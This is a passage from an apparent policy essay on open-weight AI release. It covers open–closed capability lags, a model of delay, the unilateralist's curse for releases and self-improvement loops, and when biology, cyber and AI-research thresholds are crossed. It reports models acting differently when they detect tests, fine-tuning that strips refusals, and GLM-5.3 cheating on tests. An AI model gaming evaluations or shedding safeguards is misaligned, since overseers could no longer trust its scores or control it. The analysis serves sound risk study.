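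Public tests probably make the lag look too short, since developers can train their models on similar problems. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Some of that difference may come from companies that host open models and run them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. On a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. The second test may just be harder, but Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 falls between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 looks generous.

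None of these estimates measures research ability. PostTrainBench comes closest, but because it is public, the near-tie between open and closed models on it may overstate the open models' relative ability. The estimates also leave out models that laboratories use only internally.

A developer that releases the weights of a model no better than existing open ones adds very little to what people can already get. If a leading laboratory released the weights of the best model it sells, people would get that level of ability perhaps four to eight months sooner than if they waited for a rival's open release. Releasing a stronger model that the laboratory had kept internal would save them more time.

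### Commey's model of delay

Commey analyses which actors a developer delays by withholding a model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, will look for a substitute, and so will defenders, who want to protect software and networks. Opportunists misuse a model only if it is easy to get.

Each group finds a substitute at a random time, and its chance of finding one in the next month is the same however long it has already searched. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate release gives the model to everyone, so on average it adds:

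added usefulness after t years = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to that group. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The table gives the share of the model's usefulness that release adds at three dates.

| Group | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
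| Sophisticated adversaries (0.95) | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| Defenders (0.70) | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunists (close to 0) | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |

These rates are illustrative, not estimated from data. With them, withholding delays defenders longer than the adversaries it is meant to stop. But release adds most to what the opportunists could already get, so this does not settle whether to release. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31%, keeping the model hosted in 18%, and open release with few restrictions in 7%. With a wider range of assumptions, the share for keeping it hosted rose to 32%.

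When a group has several routes to a comparable model, their rates add. Suppose a company expects a suitable rival release about once a year (a rate of 1 per year) and could distil a model itself in about two years (0.5 per year). The combined rate is 1.5 per year, so its average wait falls from twelve months to eight. After one year, release would add 22% of the model's usefulness instead of 37%.

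The groups with the most chips tend to have the most ways to get AI research ability without an open release. A second-rank company can buy access to a strong model, distil one, hire experienced staff or develop its own model. A hobbyist has fewer options, so release adds more to what they could already get, but they lack the chips to build a stronger model. The exception is a state with plenty of chips but few researchers, which could gain a great deal from release if export controls keep it from buying access and it lacks the skill to distil.

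### Why research ability strains the model

The biggest difficulty is that research gains compound. In Commey's model, someone who gets a capability six months early benefits only for those six months, but research done in that time remains useful afterward. Suppose a released model doubles a company's pace of research, and without the release the company would have got an equally good model six months later. After a year, the company has done as much research as it would have done in 24 months at its old pace, compared with 18 months' worth without the release. It keeps that extra six months' worth of work, although under the formula, release adds nothing once the substitute arrives. If its better models also speed up later research, the advantage grows.

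Research also needs compute. Commey's analysis can include a delay between getting a model and using it effectively, but a chip shortage limits how much research a group can do for as long as the shortage lasts. To account for this, the model's usefulness, q, would have to depend on each group's supply of chips.

Commey treats a substitute as either adequate or useless. A research model a few months behind the best can probably do many of the same jobs, so release may add less than the formula gives. Commey's model also assumes that each group finds a substitute independently, but a rival's open release reaches every group, including opportunists, on the same day. If an equally good open model reliably arrived within eight months, each group's only remaining gain a year after release would be what it had built in the meantime.

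### Whether followers catch up

Some evidence suggests that open releases help followers catch up. Followers can start from published weights and methods, as Z.ai did when it adapted a DeepSeek technique for GLM-5.2. Z.ai then made GLM-5.3 from the same base model and said that every gain came from post-training (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Since GLM-5.2's weights are public, another company with enough chips could have tried the same. AISI found that the lag in cyber ability had fallen to between four and seven months, from between six and ten for most of 2025. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

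The leaders could instead pull ahead by using stronger, unreleased models for their own research. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI also quotes Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. The recent acceleration at Anthropic also supports this possibility. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

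The newsletter Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. It predicts that open models will stay close in coding, where public data is plentiful and software can check the answers. Much of AI research is coding, so open models may keep up better in the coding than in choosing what to investigate.

The lag in months can stay the same while the gap in ability grows. A six-month lag equals 7 index points if closed models gain 14 points a year, and 14 points if they gain 28. But followers can keep the lag at six months only if they also double their pace, which released models may let them do.

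If the leaders pull ahead, a released model has less effect on who leads, but it could still help a follower reach a dangerous level of ability sooner.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the danger of open models taking over is limited because they consistently lag behind closed ones. He puts the lag at about six months and thinks it has been that long for several years. If closed models are safe and open ones are not, the closed models will have six months to warn people and help them prepare. Even after that, he expects defence to have the advantage.

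Alexander also writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI (make it reliably act as people intend), so he is assuming a solution to a hard problem. Six months is also useful only if people finish preparing in time. Commey gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders do so before adversaries find a substitute and before public release:

chance = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ is the length of the period in years. With Commey's baseline values of 2.5 for μ (about five months on average) and 0.95 for λ, a six-month lead gives the defenders a chance of about 60%. If the defenders needed two years on average, their chance would be about 18%.

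Research ability is also the ability most likely to change the lag between closed and open models. Alexander assumes that people who download a model can't improve it. If a future open model let them improve it, his six-month lag could shrink. If the leaders pulled ahead instead, his argument would be stronger, because safe closed models would have a larger advantage over dangerous open ones.

### Evidence that would decide

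The published lag between open and closed models could shrink even if open models were not catching up. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that some US laboratories were slowing their releases over security risks while Chinese ones pressed ahead. If a laboratory finishes a stronger model and keeps it private, open models will appear to catch up. A better measure would date closed models from when they finish training and test open and closed models on the same private problems. Companies may not want to publish this information, but they could give it to an outside evaluator, as Anthropic gave METR results for unreleased models.

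Even a reliable measure would not show why followers were catching up. To find out, researchers could compare followers' progress before and after the release of an open model that is good at research. If companies with enough chips but no access to the best closed models sped up, while similar companies that already had access did not, the release would be the most likely cause, and premise 3 would hold for the first group. If both groups sped up equally, the cause would more likely be something they shared, such as cheaper chips or newly published methods.

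A developer deciding whether to publish needs to know how many months second-rank companies and states with chips would otherwise take to get an equally good research model. Commey's list of six unmeasured inputs to the paper's model starts with a similar figure, the time sophisticated actors need to find an adequate substitute by any route.

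## Many actors deciding separately and the unilateralist's curse

Premise 4 is that if more actors have the research speed-up, more strong models will be built without adequate safeguards. This is easy to believe of malicious actors, but it could also be true if everyone meant well. When any one of many well-meaning actors can take a harmful step on its own judgement, whether the step is taken depends on the most optimistic of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

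One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought one or two dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

### The model

Bostrom and colleagues imagine N actors who could all take the same step. The step has a true value for the common good, which may be negative and which nobody knows. Each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If the true value is negative and each actor has a probability p of wrongly estimating it as positive, then:

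chance that at least one actor goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An actor misjudges the step as beneficial if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability of 16%. In a group of five, the chance that everyone judges correctly is 0.84^5, or 42%, so the harmful step happens 58% of the time. With twenty actors, it happens 97% of the time.

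Nobody in this model is selfish, and the errors are as likely to be too low as too high. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which gets further above the truth as the group grows, even though the average estimate gets closer to it.

The result depends on how large the harm is compared with the errors. If the errors were half as large, the chance would be 2% for one actor, 11% for five and 37% for twenty. The curse is therefore worst when harm is hard to judge, as it is with AI models. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

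Real actors' errors are rarely independent, because people read the same reports and make the same mistakes. The table shows how the chance of a harmful step changes when part of the variance in their errors comes from a source they all share.

| Share of the error variance in common | One actor | Five actors | Twenty actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| Half | 16% | 41% | 65% |
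| Nine-tenths | 16% | 26% | 34% |
| All | 16% | 16% | 16% |

If all actors make exactly the same error, twenty of them are no more dangerous than one. But in an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out that a shared bias towards optimism could make even a single actor likely to go ahead, a risk unrelated to the curse.

### Several developers deciding whether to release

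Suppose five developers each have a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and publishing any of them would do more harm than good. If the developers' errors in judging this are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one will publish, and the others cannot undo it.

Developers disagree about openness. According to Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*, nearly 150 companies, including OpenAI and Google, signed the July 2026 letter against new restrictions on open-weight models, but Anthropic did not. Signing doesn't commit a company to releasing the weights of its best model, and OpenAI and Google keep theirs closed.

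The editorial also says that open models suit some signatories commercially. Meta's open models undercut its rivals without hurting its advertising business, and Nvidia benefits from having many small developers who need chips. The statistical model does not include these motives. If each developer added a private gain of 0.5 to its estimate, its chance of publishing would rise from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of five would publish would rise to 84%.

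N counts only developers whose release would add something, because once one of them has published, the others' releases add little. N grows over time. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (March 2026) wrote that two or perhaps three laboratories had the best models and the resources to build the next ones. With three independent actors, the chance of a harmful release is 40%. If seven more developers reach the same level some months later, it rises to 82%. Relying on each developer's judgement may therefore delay a release without preventing it.

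The unilateralist's curse model gives a developer a reason to withhold even when it expects somebody else to publish. The developer's decision matters mainly if all the others hold back. In that case, they have all judged the release harmful, which is evidence that a developer who favors release is too optimistic.

### Many holders deciding whether to run a research loop

After a release, everyone who has the weights can decide whether to run an automated research loop, in which AI agents build a better model that then continues the work. N is now the number of holders who could get a dangerously capable model that way. N is far smaller than the number of downloads, because few holders besides second-rank companies and some states have enough research compute.

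If a million people download the weights and ten have enough chips, N is ten. With the same assumptions as before, there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten will run a loop they should not run. N can grow after the release, because the weights stay available while chips get cheaper and algorithms need fewer of them. A developer who correctly counted ten capable holders on the day of release might find forty a few years later.

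Increasing the number of capable holders from three to ten raises the chance of at least one harmful research loop from 40% to 82%, while increasing it from twenty to forty adds only about three percentage points. In the model, the harm is the same whether one actor goes ahead or several. With research loops, several are probably worse, because each could produce its own dangerous AI model. On average, ten holders would start 1.6 harmful loops and forty would start 6.3.

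Unlike the release, a loop can be stopped, at least while its owner still controls it. Suppose a warning sign appears, such as models behaving differently when they detect a test. If carrying on has a true value of −1, the chance that at least one of ten holders carries on is again 82%. Holders who have spent a lot of money may also be reluctant to stop.

A clear warning would make stopping much more likely. If the harm were three times the typical error, each holder would misjudge it about once in 700 cases, and the chance that at least one of twenty holders carried on would be less than 3%.

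According to *Iron Makes Iron*, when METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, some prominent people in AI safety said the finding made them feel physically ill, while others doubted it. They were all reacting to the same published report. Holders of model weights who run AI research loops in private would each see different evidence, probably without an outside evaluator, so their judgements could differ even more.

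### Remedies before and after publication

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which actors who care about the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. Their paper describes several ways to do this, which work better before publication than after.

Actors can pool what they know. If five actors with independent errors averaged their estimates, they would wrongly go ahead about 1% of the time instead of 58%. If half of the error variance were shared, they would do so about 10% of the time. Shared errors therefore make averaging less effective, as well as weakening the curse.

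Developers could do this before a release, since there are few of them and they know who the others are. But they are competitors, and sometimes the information is dangerous to share. Anthropic gave that reason for redacting METR's report, though Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, seems to doubt it. After a release, those who hold the weights may not know of each other.

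Each actor can also correct for the curse on its own, by assuming that it is the most optimistic member of the group and going ahead only if the step still looks good. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if good and bad steps are equally likely beforehand, each of four actors should require the step's estimated value to be at least 1 instead of 0. For a step with a true value of −1, this cuts the chance that any of the four goes ahead from 50% to about 9%. A step with a true value of +1 would still happen 94% of the time.

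This requires no communication, so it can work after publication. But each holder needs a rough idea of how many others there are, and it restrains only people who care about the harm.

Finally, actors can keep their own opinions but let the group decide. They could hold a majority vote, or each could go ahead only if it thinks a majority would approve. With five independent actors, a majority would approve a step with a true value of −1 only 3% of the time. Imagining the vote still works after publication, though optimists tend to overestimate how many people agree with them.

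Bostrom and colleagues mention a case in which scientists did defer to a group. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. AI developers could agree to a similar pause before releasing a model's weights more easily than the anonymous people holding copies could afterwards.

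The choice of voters can bias the result. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who thought the action was a bad idea and so never acquired the means to take it. A vote among companies that publish open-weight models would have this bias because it would exclude companies that keep their models closed for safety reasons.

Actors can also defer to the law, but national laws may only shift the problem from individual actors to countries, since the most optimistic country will allow what the others forbid. An American ban on release would not bind Chinese laboratories, which are now the global default for open-weight AI, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The Wire China reports that President Xi Jinping called in July for encouraging open source.

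Laws can still restrict some holders of the weights after a release. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress, includes an emergency shutdown authority, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. This authority might stop a loop in an American data centre, but it could not remove the weights from computers abroad. Because a large loop needs many chips, governments could also act through the companies that make or rent out chips. This is probably the best remedy left after publication, and it doesn't depend on the holders' goodwill.

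### Few capable actors

If danielms is right that laboratories behind the frontier lack the compute for recursive self-improvement, N hardly changes when somebody publishes the weights.

This is a good objection to counting downloads, but the curse still matters when there are few actors. The chance of a harmful step rises from 16% with one actor to 29% with two independent actors. The objection holds only if release adds no capable actors. That may be true of present models, but probably not of one that could multiply research labour several times for a company with tens of thousands of chips.

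*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* argues that open models may be much riskier if leading developers slow down. The halt to frontier development that danielms wants would give the holders of open models time to catch up.

### Reckless and hostile actors

In the model, everyone wants the common good, but some holders won't. A state might run a loop because it fears a rival will gain a permanent advantage, even if it thinks the loop is dangerous for the world. Better estimates or an imagined vote would not change its decision.

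This makes the model a poor description of such holders, but it strengthens premise 4. If each of twenty capable holders had a 5% chance of being reckless or hostile, there would be a 64% chance that at least one was, before counting honest mistakes. Such holders also make the voluntary remedies less useful, because if only the careful holders stop, the reckless ones continue with less competition. Control over chips therefore matters more than appeals to conscience.

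### More defenders and more safety research

Release also gives the model to people who would use it well. Supporters of open weights argue, as Astral Codex Ten puts it, that bad people will get such models regardless and good people can use them for defence. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* includes this defensive benefit in its economic model, on the grounds that many independent maintainers can protect software that a central team would never reach. Open release with safeguards was the best policy in 27% of cases in the quarter with the lowest assumed benefit from such participation, and in 60% of cases in the quarter with the highest.

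These results apply to misuse such as hacking, where a defender can fix the flaw that an attacker would exploit. Zhang writes that even there, an attacker needs only one success while defenders must guard everything, and early polling of experts suggests that attackers may have the advantage in the short term. It is less clear what a defender could do about a badly controlled model in someone else's data centre. Adding more laboratories that are careful doesn't make a careless one safer unless it adopts their methods.

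Safety research could help in that way, by improving everyone's judgement. If openness increased the number of capable holders from three to ten but also halved their errors, the chance of at least one harmful loop would fall from 40% to 21%. Premise 4 would then be false, even with more actors. Open weights do help safety researchers, but nobody has shown that they improve the judgement of the people running research loops by nearly that much.

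### The record of acting alone

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without society's consent has often turned out well, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and suggest that past societies were too deferential, so the curse corrected the opposite mistake.

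Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) gives a better explanation, which is that institutions often catch the errors of optimists. For example, a chemist who finds a promising molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of drug development exist to detect such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI falls into all three categories.

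Armstrong also thought that small companies needed to worry less than large ones, because governments could more easily use regulation to remove a small company's products afterwards. Open weights are an exception, because a small company's release is as permanent as a large one's, even if later testing finds a problem.

### When one party can block a good step

The curse also works in reverse when a good step needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic actor then decides whether it is taken. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) finds a similar pattern in organisations, where requiring unanimity amplifies the members' dislike of bad outcomes and dampens their liking for good ones. Letting any one member approve a project has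 the opposite effect.

An AI-research threshold could create this problem if several regulators could each veto a release. The table compares decision rules for a group of five whose members make independent errors, when the release is harmful (true value −1) and when it is beneficial (+1).

| Rule | Harmful release goes ahead | Beneficial release does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 58% | 0.01% |
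| Three of five must agree | 3% | 3% |
| Four of five must agree | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

A majority vote avoids most mistaken releases and most mistaken decisions to withhold, so a threshold does not need to give anyone a veto. Independent evaluators or a public body would be better placed to vote than the leading AI companies, which would also be protecting their own sales if they agreed among themselves to withhold weights. The 2013 version of "The Unilateralist's Curse" warns that the principle of conformity could help powerful groups cooperate, and compares them to mafia bosses whose cartel would collapse if each acted alone.

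A wrongly approved release is also permanent, whereas the group can vote again on a release it wrongly blocked. People lose the model's benefits in the meantime, and that loss may be large for those who have no other access to such a model. The difference in permanence is a reason to require four votes out of five for models whose possible harm is very large, and a simple majority for the rest.

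## Whether biological or AI-research thresholds are crossed first

The first half of premise 5 is that the harm from spreading research ability comes earlier than the harm that misuse thresholds guard against. If models always reached the biological threshold first, an AI-research threshold would seldom change a release decision.

Crossing a threshold can mean that a developer treats one of its closed models as having reached the stated level, that an open-weight model reaches the same level (whether or not anybody announces it), or that a study shows people achieve more with a model's help. In the table, "precaution" means the developer acted because it could not rule out the ability, and "finding" means it concluded that the model had the ability.

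| Field | Developer treats a closed model as having reached the threshold | Open-weight model reaches the same level | Study of real uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | May 2025, Anthropic (precaution); July 2025, OpenAI (precaution) | Probably between August 2025 and June 2026, judging mostly by general ability | February 2026: no significant effect on novices using mid-2025 models |
| AI research | Anthropic had not declared it by 5 November 2026 | No declared level to compare with | November 2026: Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI; not a randomized trial |
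| Cyber | February 2026, OpenAI, High (precaution); September 2026, OpenAI, Critical (finding) | High: probably by August 2026; Critical: not shown | 2026: demonstrations without a comparison group |

### Closed models and biology

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections its policy required for models able to help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The company had not established that the model could do this, but it could no longer rule it out. In July, OpenAI also took a precaution by treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, its category for models that give novices enough extra help to create known biological threats.

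Anthropic now has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Its models have reached CB-1, but Anthropic judged in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that they had not reached CB-2. The margin may be small. Zhang quotes Anthropic admitting in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic expected that ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible".

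### A trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions.

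Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but nobody received instructions for the tasks. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Nine successes are too few to tell whether AI hindered people or helped them a lot. By a standard formula, reliably detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate would require about 300 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had.

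Other results suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached that step. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

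The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models give novices a very large benefit, but it doesn't show that the two companies were wrong to take precautions. They had to decide before the results existed, and even a modest increase in the number of capable novices could matter when the possible harm is an epidemic. The result also doesn't apply to 2026 models, which are much stronger.

### Open-weight models and biology

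OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before its release in August 2025 help establish when this ability arrived in open models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical skill, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, which cut refusals almost to zero, and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks.

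The altered model did slightly better than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, on one of four in-house biology tests and worse on the other three. Existing open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba came close to the altered gpt-oss on most of the tests, and the researchers probably underestimated those models because they had not fine-tuned them. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological ability available in open models but would not significantly advance it. So the best open models in August 2025 were probably still below OpenAI's High level.

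By June 2026, at least one open model had probably reached OpenAI's High threshold in biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, and a few months before that is still well after the release of ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had treated as High in biology. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and OpenAI treated the coding version of GPT-5.2 as High in biology too.

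This evidence is indirect, since a model can match another overall and still be worse at biology. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 doesn't help, because it measured how often and in how much detail the model answered sensitive questions, not whether its answers were correct. As another rough check, adding the usual lag of open models, about four to eight months, to July 2025 gives a date between November 2025 and March 2026, which fits the other evidence.

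An open model could thus reach the level without the protections that closed models had. SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in its tests, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did refuse most openly malicious cyber requests, so its refusals depend on how the user presents the task. According to The Next Web, Z.ai published no safety framework for the model.

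### AI research

Developers were slower to declare a threshold crossed in AI research than in biology, although there is better evidence of a real effect in AI research. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI was substantially speeding up the company's research by November 2026, when Anthropic had still not said it had met its own threshold.

OpenAI did not rate the coding version of GPT-5.2 as High in self-improvement. In September 2026, the company announced that it had an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's research staff get 3.1 working days of effort from agents for every eight hours they work themselves, but agents still rarely do high-level planning. This sounds close to OpenAI's definition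 of High, which is giving every researcher help equivalent to a mid-career engineer, though an agent may produce less in a day's effort than an engineer would. Business Today quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". Full automation would make a model Critical, but a model can be High without it.

OpenAI also tested gpt-oss for research ability, but less stringently than for biology and cyberattacks. Wallace and colleagues left self-improvement out of their worst-case tests because they thought the model was far below the High threshold and that some extra fine-tuning would probably not change this much. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the unaltered model's results on three tests, which involved fixing reported bugs in public software, reproducing code changes by OpenAI's engineers, and replicating AI papers. The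 model scored no better than OpenAI's existing closed models and was below the High threshold.

Skipping the fine-tuning was reasonable for a model so far from the threshold. It would be risky for a model close to the threshold, because Zheng and colleagues later raised GLM-5.3's score on a research test by nearly a third by fine-tuning it.

### Cyberattacks as a comparison

In August 2025, according to Wallace and colleagues, leading models were still well below High in cyber ability. OpenAI first treated a model as High in this field, as a precaution, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It reached the next threshold, Critical, seven months later. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentioned preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might be Critical, and two weeks later *Path to Astra* confirmed it. The company said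 that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Open models followed quickly. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected defenders. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in 410 attempts on known flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times. That difference could easily be due to chance.

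Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Mythos Preview. A month earlier, Kimi K3 had failed on all 41 flaws in a similar test. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, which probably explains part of the jump. The order in which open models cross thresholds may therefore depend heavily on what developers choose to train them for.

A high score on one test does not show that GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview in general, or that it meets OpenAI's definition of Critical. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, often completed the early stages of the long attack scenarios in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, but solved none of them. Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 could carry out some multi-stage attacks. But Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that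 the model broke its instructions in separate tests, so some of its scores may overstate its skill.

### The thresholds use different scales

The lower biological thresholds measure how much a model helps a novice, while most AI-research thresholds measure how much it speeds up experts. A model can help a novice with knowledge that any biologist has, but to help an expert it must do useful work faster or better than the expert would. A developer should therefore expect a model that is equally good at both subjects to reach the lower biological thresholds first.

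| Field | Thresholds for help to people with little expertise | Thresholds for help to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | OpenAI's High; Anthropic's CB-1 | Anthropic's CB-2 |
| AI research | Threshold Two, proposed by Clymer and colleagues | OpenAI's High; Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration |

Comparing OpenAI's High threshold in biology with its High threshold in self-improvement therefore means comparing novices in one field with experts in another. Comparing Anthropic's CB-2 with its AI-research threshold would be fairer for experts, but it is unclear which of those would be crossed first. Anthropic had declared neither crossed when METR published its assessment. In February 2026 it was having trouble ruling out that its models could help state weapons programmes, but by November it also expected it might soon meet the AI-research threshold.

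The biological and AI-research measures also use different units. In the pooled estimate by Hong and colleagues, AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a task by 1.4. If AI multiplied the pace of AI progress by 1.4, a year's progress would take less than nine months. Deciding which effect is larger requires a judgement about how much harm each would cause.

### Why the order may differ for open models

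For an ordinary downloader, a model could be dangerous in biology long before it was much use for frontier AI research. A closed model can cross an AI-research threshold inside a company that has the chips and staff to use it, but an equally capable open model would help most downloaders much less. A novice in biology needs far less computing power. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day. At OpenAI, the median researcher who uses coding agents uses more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users more than $7,000.

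Data filtering might reverse this order, because developers can leave dangerous biology out of the training data much more easily than they can leave out machine learning. Open developers could then publish models that are strong at AI research but have little knowledge of virology.

OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of biology in several datasets. Yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the filtering had not produced easy gains in safety. More thorough filtering might do better, but anyone who downloads the model can train it on biology data.

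Developers of open models might also reach the research threshold sooner because they train their models heavily on coding and agent work. The near-tie between open and closed models on PostTrainBench fits this explanation, though the benchmark covers only the training of small models.

If any of Anthropic's models crossed its AI-research threshold, they were probably the ones it finished training between July and October 2026. If the usual lag of four to eight months holds, an equally capable open model would appear between November 2026 and June 2027, about a year after open models probably reached High in biology. This is a rough guess, because the usual estimates of the lag don't cover research ability or unreleased models.

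### How far the order can be stated

The order is clearest in developers' declarations about closed models, where biology came first. Anthropic and OpenAI both took precautions over biology in mid-2025, more than a year before Anthropic said that it might soon reach its AI-research threshold. Part of that gap comes from different standards of proof. The companies acted on biology when they could not rule the ability out, but Anthropic was still evaluating the data on AI research after METR had found a near-doubling in the rate of improvement. Even under the biological standard, Anthropic would have had little reason to act on AI research before February 2026, when METR agreed that the risk was very low, so biology would still have come first by at least nine months.

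The studies of real uplift can't show which threshold is crossed first. METR's evidence of acceleration comes from autumn 2026, while Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025. At about that time, a METR trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. AI research may therefore appear to be ahead only because its uplift was measured later. Repeating the biology trial with the models that Anthropic's researchers now use would give a much better comparison, particularly with several hundred people in each group.

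Open models probably also crossed the biological threshold first, if that threshold is the precautionary level that OpenAI set for novices. But no published test measures an open model against an AI-research threshold after serious fine-tuning, so open models may have crossed that one earlier.

The first half of premise 5 therefore looks false for closed models and probably false for open ones. That would make an AI-research threshold redundant only if developers obeyed the biological one. The Next Web quotes SaferAI's Henry Papadatos as saying the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", but Z.ai published GLM-5.2 anyway.

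The harm from research ability would also take longer to appear after release, because a downloader has to build a stronger model before anyone can misuse it or lose control of it. A cyberattack can happen within a day of release. In one of Anthropic's tests, according to Kumari, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two publicly known flaws into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40.

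## Whether the AI-research threshold should outrank misuse thresholds

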